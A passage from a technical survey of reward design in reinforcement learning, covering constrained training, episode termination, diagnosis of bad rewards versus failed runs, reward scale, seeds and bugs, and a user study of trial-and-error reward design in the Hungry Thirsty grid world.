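In the room example, suppose the robot may leave in at most 5% of episodes, with η = 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0. While an untrained robot always leaves, the multiplier rises by 0.95 per update. After 21 updates it is 19.95, so the total reward is −20.45 for leaving and −19.9 for staying. The robot now stays, and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update. If the robot hasn't improved after about 11 updates, leaving becomes the better choice again and the multiplier jumps back up. Once the robot can reach the goal reliably, staying is better even without the penalty, and the multiplier can fall to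 zero.

The example also shows a weakness, which is that the agent may swing back and forth between two kinds of behaviour. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, note that methods with learned multipliers usually satisfy the limits by the end of training, but are sensitive to settings such as the initial multipliers and often train unstably. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) also adapts the weights of penalty terms during training. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) aims to train robots without a reward function.

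Kim and colleagues avoid multipliers. They add a barrier for each limit to the return:

maximise J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t

The logarithm drops steeply as the agent gets close to a limit and is nearly flat when the agent is far below it. A higher t confines the effect to a narrower zone next to the limit. The formula has no value for an agent that is over the limit, as a beginner usually is, so the program sets a temporary limit just above the agent's current level:

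temporary limit = max(dₖ, Cₖ(π) + αdₖ)

For example, suppose the robot's body may touch the ground in at most 2.5% of steps, but early in training it does so in 40%. With α = 0.02, the temporary limit is 40.05%. When contact falls to 30% of steps, the limit falls to 30.05%. The agent therefore faces the full 2.5% limit only once it is close to meeting it.

The walking reward has only three terms, for following the command, saving torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints cover the other requirements, including joint limits, body contact, slipping, foot height and the pattern of steps. The limit on the step pattern is deliberately looser than the safety limits, allowing up to a quarter of the feet, on average, to be out of step with the prescribed gait.

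Kim and colleagues trained seven robots in this way, from an 11 kg four-legged machine to the 135 kg humanoid Atlas. They changed only the reward weight for torque between robots, and all seven met every limit in simulation. They also tested two of the four-legged robots outdoors. In about 25 minutes of recordings from one of them, joint angles were outside their range 0.7% of the time, against a limit of 2.5%. Joint speed and torque were outside their ranges 0.1% and 0.2% of the time.

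Limits in physical units are easier to choose than penalty weights. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet by 10 centimetres can enter that number, but would need trial runs to choose a weight. The engineers still had to adjust several limits to the size of each robot, and they set Atlas's hip range after watching videos of it walking. They derived other thresholds from training logs.

Poor barrier settings can also cause a policy to exceed a limit that the designer chose correctly. Kim and colleagues limited the average unwanted body movement to 0.35. With t = 100, the average settled at 0.32 when α was 0.002, but at 0.44 when α was 0.2. With α = 0.02, it was 0.24 at t = 10 and 0.45 at t = 1000.

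### Ending the episode on a violation

A simpler method is to stop the episode as soon as the agent does something unacceptable. Seo and colleagues stop the episode when any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. The agent loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

Ending the episode when the agent falls works like a penalty that grows as the agent improves, so the designer doesn't need to schedule the increase. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that would have earned an average of r per step for a long time loses about 100r when the episode ends. An agent that earns 0.1 per step early in training therefore loses about 10 by falling, and loses about 200 once it earns 2 per step.

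The method depends on the sign of the rewards. If expected penalties outweigh expected rewards, the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode than by continuing, as the robot did when it left the room. Designers therefore combine the method with survival rewards or replace negative totals with zero. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a fixed termination penalty of 10, which is another weight for the designer to choose.

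An episode that ends because time runs out needs different treatment, since the agent has not failed. When the T1 robot reaches its 30-second limit, the training program fills in an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

The designer must also decide which violations end an episode. Wang and colleagues stop the episode when the torso is too low or moves too fast, so the robot doesn't spend training time lying on the floor. But a robot whose episodes always end when it stumbles gets little practice at recovering. *Shape Your Body* therefore relaxes its stopping rule during training. At first, an episode ends if the torso falls below 80% of its normal height, but this threshold drops to zero as the coefficient c rises and the penalties become stricter.

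### Multiplying terms instead of adding them

A weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another, whereas in a product of factors between 0 and 1, a single factor near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. Jaeger and colleagues' driving reward uses a product for lesser faults, so a car that makes no progress gets nothing for obeying the speed limit. The product also cannot be negative, so these faults never give the agent a reason to end the episode early.

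Multiplication, however, makes early learning harder. If a reward has six factors and an untrained agent scores 0.3 on each, the average is 0.3, while the product is 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007. Raising one factor to 0.4 increases the average by 0.017 but the product by only 0.0002. With a product, the agent therefore gets a useful signal only when it is already fairly good at everything.

Designers can limit this problem by multiplying only the parts that are worthless without each other. The reward in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* is a weighted sum, but its gait term is a product of six factors for the timing of the feet. A robot that moves one foot correctly and drags the other gets little from this term but can still earn the separate rewards for following the commanded speed.

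The designer no longer has to weigh the multiplied terms against each other, but still has to decide how quickly each factor falls. If speeding reduces the reward by 10%, a car that makes 20% more progress by speeding still earns 8% more reward (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If speeding halves the reward, the same car earns 40% less than it would without speeding.

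## Telling a bad reward from a failed training run

When a trained agent behaves badly, the designer has to decide what to fix, but can rarely identify the cause from the behaviour alone. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour. The agent may be stuck in a local optimum, a setting such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the network) may be off, or the code may have a bug. The random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the random choices during training, may also have produced an unlucky run. A designer who rewrites a sound reward because of a software bug may introduce a second fault.

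### The cheetah on its back

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated task in which a two-legged robot can only move forwards or backwards. The reward is its speed, and the aim is a running gait. Irpan describes a training run in which the robot instead learned to slide forward on its back. His best guess at how it got there is as follows:

1. While moving at random, the robot found that falling forward scored better than standing still.
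2. The policy came to fall forward every time.
3. It then found that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which scored slightly more.
4. The policy came to backflip every time, which left the robot on its back.
5. From there, it was easier to learn to move forward lying down than to learn to get up and run.

In this account, each change raised the return, so the algorithm was working as intended. To learn to run, the robot would have had to stop sliding and practise standing up, which earns less reward at first.

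Irpan saw a simpler case on Reacher, the task with the two-segment arm. The network's initial weights happened to produce extreme outputs, so the arm applied almost full force at every joint and spun. To stop spinning, it needed several braking actions in a row. Suppose one action in ten is random and half of the random actions brake the arm. The probability that five braking actions in a row start at any given step is then 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

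Irpan thinks local optima like these are much more common than reward hacking, though this is his impression rather than a count. The agent's behavior can look the same in both cases. Someone who saw only a video of the cheetah might conclude that the reward needed a term for staying upright.

### Comparing two returns

The most useful test compares the return of the wanted behaviour with the return of the learned behaviour. Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* calls this the Optimization Verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. If the learned controller flies worse than a human pilot, the team computes the return of both flights under the reward used in training. If the pilot's flight has the higher return, the reward ranks the flights correctly and the learning is at fault. Otherwise, the reward is at fault, because it doesn't score the better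 flight higher.

Suppose the cheetah's episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns a reward equal to its speed in metres per second. Running at 5 metres per second returns 5,000, and sliding at 2 metres per second returns 2,000. Running scores more, so if the trained robot slides, the learning is at fault. If the robot could slide at 6 metres per second, it would get 6,000 and the reward would be at fault. The reward was also at fault for the boat that circled in a lagoon, since the boat outscored human players.

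*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compares four popular algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. The reward includes a bonus for every step without a fall, so a robot that just stays up for all 1,000 steps collects about 1,000. The paper reports that DDPG learned to do this, with an average return of 1,632. TRPO, a policy gradient method, averaged 2,965 with the same reward, so the reward allowed much better behaviour that DDPG failed to find.

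Telling a bad reward from a failed training run requires looking at the agent's behaviour as well as its score. On Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, curling up and flailing earns about 130, more than the average scores of PPO (107), ACKTR (50) and DDPG (31). A learning curve that climbs to 130 therefore looks like success even though the robot isn't swimming. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues recommend showing the learned policy in action. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of the machine learning library, also advises watching the agent because learning curves can hide a bug or an exploit.

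Without such a comparison, designers often try another algorithm. Mannor writes in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* that this rarely works, because most of the effort in real problems goes into defining them. He gives no measurements, and switching algorithms did work on Hopper. But if the unwanted behaviour has a higher return than the intended one, a better algorithm will only find it more reliably.

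### When the comparison misleads

The designer has to compute both returns with the discount factor used in training. Suppose a robot can either earn 1 per step by sliding, or spend 300 steps getting up for no reward and then earn 10 per step by running until the episode ends at step 1,000.

| Discount factor | Return from sliding | Return from getting up and running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 7,000 |
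| 0.999 | about 630 | about 3,700 |
| 0.99 | about 100 | about 49 |

If the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99, sliding was the better choice, and the designer should raise the discount factor before trying another algorithm. A designer who added up the rewards without discounting them would instead blame the learning algorithm.

The designer may still change the reward when the test shows that the learning is at fault. The test only shows whether the reward fails to be desirable or learnable. For the robot that learned to leave the room, the test shows a failure of learning, but removing the step penalty from the reward is an easy fix.

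The result also applies only to the behaviours compared. Suppose the desired behaviour returns 1,000, a clumsy beginner gets 200, and an undiscovered loophole returns 1,200. At first, the test correctly identifies learning as the problem. Once the designer improves the algorithm, the agent may find the loophole, and the same test will then identify the reward as the problem.

Sometimes the environment is at fault. Irpan heard of a simulated arm that was meant to reach towards a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table but did not fix the table in place. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target happened to land next to the arm's tip. This may well have scored as much as reaching properly, so comparing returns could suggest that the reward was at fault, although the simplest fix is to anchor the table. Ng's lecture slides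 on the helicopter project list the simulator, the learning algorithm and the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) as possible sources of failure. If a controller beats the pilot's return in the simulator but not on the real helicopter, the simulator is the first thing to check.

### When there is no example to compare

The test needs an example of the desired behaviour, or at least an estimate of its return. A pilot can provide an example by flying a helicopter, but nobody can demonstrate a good gait for a new robot that is too complicated to control by hand.

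In a simulator, a planning program can sometimes supply the example by trying out possible actions and picking the best, without training a policy. Irpan points to a 2012 system that controlled the same kinds of simulated robots this way in nearly real time, with results he thought compared well with those of trained policies. He also cites a comparison on Atari games in which tree search easily outscored DQN. The search had an unfair advantage because it could try moves in the game itself, but that doesn't matter for diagnosis, since the result still shows that a higher score was possible under the same reward.

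A designer can also calculate returns on paper, as Knox and colleagues did when they compared crashing with staying parked. Their other comparison is between the learned behaviour and the same behaviour with only the unwanted part removed. This is easier to do for a car that briefly leaves its lane than for a cheetah on its back.

Comparing the learned behaviour's score with a demonstration's can wrongly suggest that the reward is bad if the demonstration is poor. For example, if the reward penalises jerky movement and a person steers the robot jerkily by remote control, the learned behaviour may score higher just because the demonstration was jerky. If the only demonstration is a video, the designer may lack the motor forces needed to compute part of the reward.

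### The same reward with different settings

If the wanted behaviour has the higher return, the designer still has to find out why the agent didn't learn it. Henderson and colleagues kept the task and its reward fixed and changed one setting at a time. The following returns are averages over five runs.

| What they changed | Task and algorithm | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy network | Hopper, PPO | 2,790 with two layers of 64 units; 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units |
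| Formula that each unit applies to its input | HalfCheetah, OpenAI's version of TRPO | 205 with tanh; 1,045 with ReLU |
| Software implementation | HalfCheetah, TRPO | 1,939 with the original code; 834 and 205 with two other versions |

A designer who had tried only the large network on Hopper might have blamed the reward. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network as with the small one, by a standard measure of the difference between policies. They suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or a tighter limit on each update.

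The three implementations of TRPO used the same settings, so the differences in their results came from details of the code that papers often leave out. Someone who copies a published reward and settings but uses another implementation may therefore get a much worse result.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every return by 100, so the best policy stays the same and the reward is just as desirable. However, the change in scale can determine whether a neural network learns from the reward.

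In the simple policy gradient update, the policy changes in proportion to G − b, an episode's return minus the average return. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number the agent learns. θ starts at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent tries A once and gets a return 1 above average. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, where 0.5 is the slope of the log-probability of A at θ = 0.

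| Rewards multiplied by | Change in θ | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 50.01% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |

At the largest scale, the agent almost stops trying B after one lucky episode, even if B is better. At the smallest scale, it learns about 100 times more slowly than at the middle scale.

Here the designer could cancel the effect by changing the learning rate. That is not enough for an algorithm that also trains a network to estimate values, because the network's outputs have to match the size of the returns. Those outputs usually start near zero, whereas rewards in HumanoidStandup, a standard task, can reach the millions. With very small rewards, the difference in value between a good and a bad action can be too small to distinguish from the network's errors.

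Henderson and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on DDPG, whose users often multiply rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01. The effect varied between tasks and depended on whether the network rescaled its internal signals, so the paper gives no single best factor. Before rewriting a reward, a designer can therefore try multiplying the whole reward by 10 or 0.1, which leaves the balance between its terms unchanged.

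### Unlucky seeds

Two runs with the same code, settings and reward can still end very differently. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a paper on Atari agents, explains that bad initial weights or bad random actions early in training can lead an agent into a local optimum from which it never reaches a high return. Unlike a model trained on a fixed dataset, the agent collects its own data, so an early mistake also affects what it learns from later.

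Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some will look more striking than others, so this p-value does not show how often such a difference occurs, but the example does show that five runs can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. Several years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most published benchmark comparisons still ignored the uncertainty of having only a few runs.

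This matters to a designer choosing between two rewards. Suppose each reward leads to success in 70% of runs. In five runs with either reward, the chance that all five succeed is 17%, and the chance that two or fewer succeed is 16%. The designer could therefore see five successes with one reward and two with the other, even though the rewards are equally good.

The number of runs needed depends on the question. If training with a reward succeeds 70% of the time, three runs are usually enough to show that the reward is learnable, because there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed. To reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80%, the designer would need about 290 runs with each reward, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

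### Weeks lost to bugs

When Irpan started at Google Brain, he expected to reproduce a published algorithm, Normalized Advantage Function, in two to three weeks. He had experience with deep reinforcement learning and could ask questions of the paper's first author, who was an intern at Brain. The reproduction took six weeks because of several software bugs.

To show why such bugs are hard to find, Irpan describes his results on Pendulum, a task in which the agent applies force to balance a pendulum upright. The state is three numbers, the action is one number, and the reward rises as the pendulum gets closer to vertical. After fixing all the bugs, he trained the agent with ten random seeds, and three of the runs failed. He says a 30% failure rate counts as working. If his supervised learning code failed that often, he would be confident that it had a bug.

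Bugs are harder to diagnose when correct code also fails often. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance of a bug, and that a bug makes every run fail. If correct code failed only 1% of the time, a single failed run would raise the probability of a bug to 99%. If correct code fails 30% of the time, one failed run raises it only to 77%, and reaching 97% takes three failed runs in a row, each of which may last hours.

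Irpan quotes a comment that Andrej Karpathy wrote while at OpenAI. Karpathy had needed about six weeks to get a policy gradient program to work half the time on a set of problems. He wrote that supervised learning "wants to work", while reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". After a mistake in supervised learning, the network has usually still learned something, but a mistake in reinforcement learning can easily leave a policy that is worse than random.

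*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Matthew Rahtz, 2018) describes a side project to reproduce a method in which an agent learns from human judgements of video clips. Rahtz thought three months was a pessimistic estimate, but the project took about eight. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

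One fault held him up for a couple of months. The program was rescaling the rewards and the image data wrongly, but the network that predicted the rewards was accurate, so nothing seemed wrong there. He found the fault almost by accident, while trying to work out why giving the network the difference between successive video frames worked surprisingly well. The subtraction had removed the background, which suggested a problem with the scale of the images. In another case, he corrected a mistake in the code and training stopped working altogether, although the network's accuracy stayed the same.

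Rahtz also found that a success can be misleading. Near the end of the project, he reran settings he had trusted to teach an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square, and they worked only one time in three. The project cost about $850 in rented computing. Training an agent to play the video game Pong took ten hours on 16 processor cores, so three seeds took 480 core-hours.

He advises running fewer experiments and thinking longer before each one. When a run took ten hours, he lost a week by testing each idea as soon as it occurred to him. He also recommends recording every measurement that might help. He found one of these, the policy's entropy, much more sensitive than the reward. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and if it drops to almost zero early on, the agent has stopped exploring.

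A quicker way to find bugs is to test the program on tasks small enough that the right answer is known. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the manual for a software library, recommends a guide by Andy Jones and supplies such tasks, called probe environments. If a task lasts one step, has one possible action and always gives a reward of 1, the estimated value of the starting state should soon reach 1. If it doesn't, the fault must be in the code or settings for estimating values. If the task lasts two steps and gives that reward only at the end, the first state's value should equal the discount factor. A task with two actions, only one of which earns a reward, then tests whether the policy learns to choose the rewarded action. These runs can take seconds, and they rule out many bugs before the designer starts to doubt the reward.

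### Has the field moved on?

Two years after Irpan's post, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had solved most of the problems Irpan raised. He takes "works" to mean that training no longer succeeds with some seeds and fails completely with others. He argues that agents now meet this standard because better algorithms and training on many machines at once let them find good solutions consistently.

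Tessler concedes that the settings still matter. He tested TD3, a successor to DDPG, with different discount factors. On Hopper, the best was 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps ahead, and higher values made learning unstable. Swimmer needed a longer horizon. In earlier results, TD3 had failed completely on a simulated humanoid task, but with a little tuning, he got results close to the best published at the time. Anyone who relied on the earlier results would have blamed the algorithm or the reward when the settings were at fault.

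Tessler wrote mainly about simulated control tasks. A year later, *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) found that researchers had tested most proposed solutions only in simulation and that many methods had not yet been shown to work in real use.

Walking robots have since become a clear success. In *Deployment ready RL pitfalls lessons and best practices*, a talk for robot engineers, Morgenstein describes four-legged robots that learn entirely in simulation and then do things in the real world that he and others had thought impossible. Training has become much faster too. Irpan was disheartened that simulated robots in a 2017 project needed about 6,400 processor-hours to learn to run and jump over obstacles. In 2025, Seo and colleagues' humanoids needed only 15 minutes to learn to walk. The tasks and hardware differ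 too much for an exact comparison, but at 15 minutes per run, a designer can try ten seeds in two and a half hours, which makes unlucky seeds much easier to rule out.

The complaint about seeds still holds for tasks that are hard to explore, such as MysteryPath, where most runs failed in the 2026 experiments on exploration bonuses. Distributed training can also add variation. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a common design, in which some programs collect experience while another updates the network, can give results that are hard to reproduce even with the same settings.

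Small changes to the numbers in a reward can prevent learning. Müller and Kudenko showed this on small tasks in their 2025 experiments with shifted potentials.

Debugging has improved least, judging by the advice that software projects give their users. AgileRL still calls reinforcement learning "notoriously tricky to get working". WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, which also covers language model training, warns that an algorithm that works in a paper can become unstable when a user changes the environment, reward or model size. These guides give no failure rates, and their writers hear mostly from users whose runs have failed. The warning still matters to reward designers, because settings that worked with the old reward can fail with a new one, and the failure may look like a fault in the new reward.

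## Trial-and-error reward design and its effects

Premise 5 is that only training shows whether an agent can learn from a reward. Designers who accept this premise use trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again.

Nearly all the practitioners whom researchers have asked design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Trial and error was how 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest reward. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. Most survey respondents judged a reward by the results of training, with 18 watching the trained agent and 15 plotting a performance measure. Only two scored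 example trajectories, which requires no training.

### Two reasons to change a reward

Seven people in the survey changed the reward to close a loophole their agent was exploiting, and thirteen changed it to help the agent learn after progress leveled off. Closing a loophole corrects how the reward defines the task, while helping a stuck agent only changes the guidance it gets.

Designers can safely experiment with hints if a fixed task metric decides whether the result is good, because a harmful hint then leads to a low score. Changing the statement of the task has no such safeguard. Suppose a designer gets a parked car to drive by lowering its crash penalty from 1,000 to 10. If the lower penalty is a hint, the designer can still compare the car's crash rate with the rate people would accept. If the reward is the only statement of the task, the change makes crashes count 100 times less,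 and a higher return under the new reward would not show that the car drives better.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one as part of the task and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. In practice, designers often use one function for both purposes. Even Sutton and Barto, who advise against using the reward to tell the agent how to do a task, add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward in their textbook.

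### A grid world with food and water

Hints that suit one learner may not suit another. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Walls block some moves. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating satisfies hunger for one step, but it works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% on each later step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

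Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each of the states [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to hint that drinking is useful can make the first number lower than the second.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents ten times on each of 5,196 rewards with values between −1 and 1. They added up the task metric over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward scored well only if the agent learned quickly. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. In a second experiment, they compared Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C (another policy gradient method) on 107 rewards written by people.

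The table gives Kendall's τ, the measure on which the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based. A value of 0 means two rankings are unrelated. If there are no ties, τ = 0.1 means 55% of reward pairs have the same order in both settings.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
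| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A reward's success with one learner thus said very little about its success with another. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data. A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better over the wider range of contexts D:

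E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁], but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Here M is the task metric of the trained policy.

### What the low correlations mean

The learning rate cannot affect which policy is best, so differences in performance between learning rates are due only to learnability. For example, with the reward [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the agent spent about 78,000 steps without hunger during training at a learning rate of 0.05, but only about 28,000 at 0.25. These are averages over 1,000 further runs, so luck does not explain the difference.

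The discount factor, by contrast, can change which policy is best. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] led to about 99,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 10,000 at 0.5. Suppose the agent is hungry and thirsty, and the food is five steps from the water. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying hungry and thirsty forever returns −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If the agent drinks and does not get thirsty again on the way to the food, the walk returns −0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) ≈ −0.19. Eating afterwards is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, or 0.06 when discounted over five steps. The trip therefore returns −0.13 at best, which is worse than −0.1, so the agent is right never to drink. The reward is undesirable at this discount factor, and a better algorithm would not help.

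Random variation between runs also lowers the correlations. Even two rankings made with identical settings but different seeds would not agree perfectly, and the paper does not report how closely they would match. In the most extreme case from the comparison of algorithms, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs. In 30 more runs, it averaged about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller difference but still large and statistically significant.

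The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the best of the 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.99, worked well at all three discount factors. Over 1,000 runs, it did about as well as the reward that had ranked first at 0.5, and at 0.8 it scored about 107,000, compared with 88,000 for the previous top reward. It is the task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither the scaling nor the subtraction affects which policy is best. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the unaltered task metric. These results suggest trying the task metric with different scales and constants before adding hints. This approach isn't guaranteed to work, because at a learning rate of 0.25, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] scored about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for another reward.

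These results support premise 5 and add a complication: a training run answers the question only for the learner that the designer used.

### Thirty experts and one hour

To see how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and explained their thinking aloud. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best-performing agents. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

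The researchers then used a planning algorithm to compute the best policy under each submitted reward and discount factor, so learning errors could not affect the results. They counted a reward as valid if this policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that did not encode the task in every layout.

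A designer using trial and error can easily miss this fault. The program picked a new layout for each agent, and eight of the twelve possible layouts have food and water in adjacent corners. A participant who trained three agents had a (2/3)³ ≈ 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

Almost all participants (97%) added shaping to their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The participants' bonus may have encouraged this, because shaping helps many algorithms learn this task faster and the researchers judged agents by cumulative performance. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half of them identified a specific error before making a change at least once, so their search was not entirely guesswork.

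Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards. They retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the final one. For instance, participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The much larger reward values may explain the lower score, since the scale of a reward affects how a network learns.

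The 68% figure depends on a lenient test, in which a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per episode, counts as overfitting even if it appears with just one of the three algorithms. When the researchers instead averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. Neither test used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some people may have picked a reward that was worse everywhere, which is a poor choice but not overfitting by the paper's formal definition.

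### Forgetting that rewards add up

Most of the invalid rewards arose because participants ranked the four states by how good they are and gave better states higher numbers. Booth and colleagues heard this reasoning from 83% of the participants. However, an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so how long it stays in a state matters as much as how good the state is.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

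Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the small grid. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%, so most trips fail before the agent can eat. Even a successful trip isn't worthwhile, because the agent eats for about nine steps before thirst returns, spends one step fed but thirsty, and then walks nine steps back hungry and thirsty.

| Behaviour over 28 steps | Return, ignoring discounting |
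|---|---|
| Stay at the water and drink | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |
| Successful trip to the food and back | 9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = 2.35 |

Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not be enough. Drinking would then return 0 and the successful trip −0.35, because the penalties on the way back cancel the reward for eating. Participant P5 noticed this problem in another reward function, where the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high because the agent incurs it on the walk back to the water.

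By the same arithmetic, a reward can be valid in one layout and invalid in another. Participant P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. When the food is nine steps away, a successful trip returns 13.55, slightly less than the 14 from drinking over the same time. When the food is three steps away, the trip returns 10.85 and drinking returns only 8.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, yet P23's own reward function gives the agent 0.5 per step for doing this. Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone found a similarly short-sighted approach in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

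These mistakes affect whether a reward is desirable, which is separate from Premise 5's concern with whether an agent can learn from it. A few lines of arithmetic can reveal such mistakes without training an agent.

### When the best reward is not the designer's own

Tuning a reward to a particular learner makes it less general, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) give a theoretical argument for doing so in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They ask which reward evolution should build into an animal. Evolution selects for fitness, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity. They define the optimal reward as the reward with which a learner achieves the highest expected fitness in a randomly chosen environment. The definition has the same form as the one in *MLREF*, with an animal's fitness in place of the task metric. The search for this reward later became known as the optimal reward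 problem, the title of a 2011 dissertation by Sorg.

A limited agent may need a reward different from the designer's measure, whereas a perfect maximiser never does, because no other policy can score higher on that measure than the one it finds. Suppose an agent always plans exactly two steps ahead. A snack worth 0.1 is two steps to its right, a meal worth 1 is ten steps to its left, and eating either ends the episode. Under the designer's reward, the agent takes the snack because the meal is too far away to appear in its plans. If the designer gives no reward for the snack and 0.01 for each step left, the agent walks to the meal and scores 1 instead of 0.1 on the original measure.

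Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the original version of Hungry Thirsty, where an agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each with its best learning and exploration rates from a small set. Rewarding only eating worked very poorly. The best reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which makes hunger slightly worse when the agent is also thirsty. This difference had to be close to 0.04, because larger ones could keep the agent free of thirst more of the time, but it then ate too rarely.

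A second experiment separated the reward from fitness more sharply. Food appeared inside closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward penalized hunger less while a box was opening (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as food appeared. With the best reward based on eating alone, the agent had to start learning about boxes when the food appeared.

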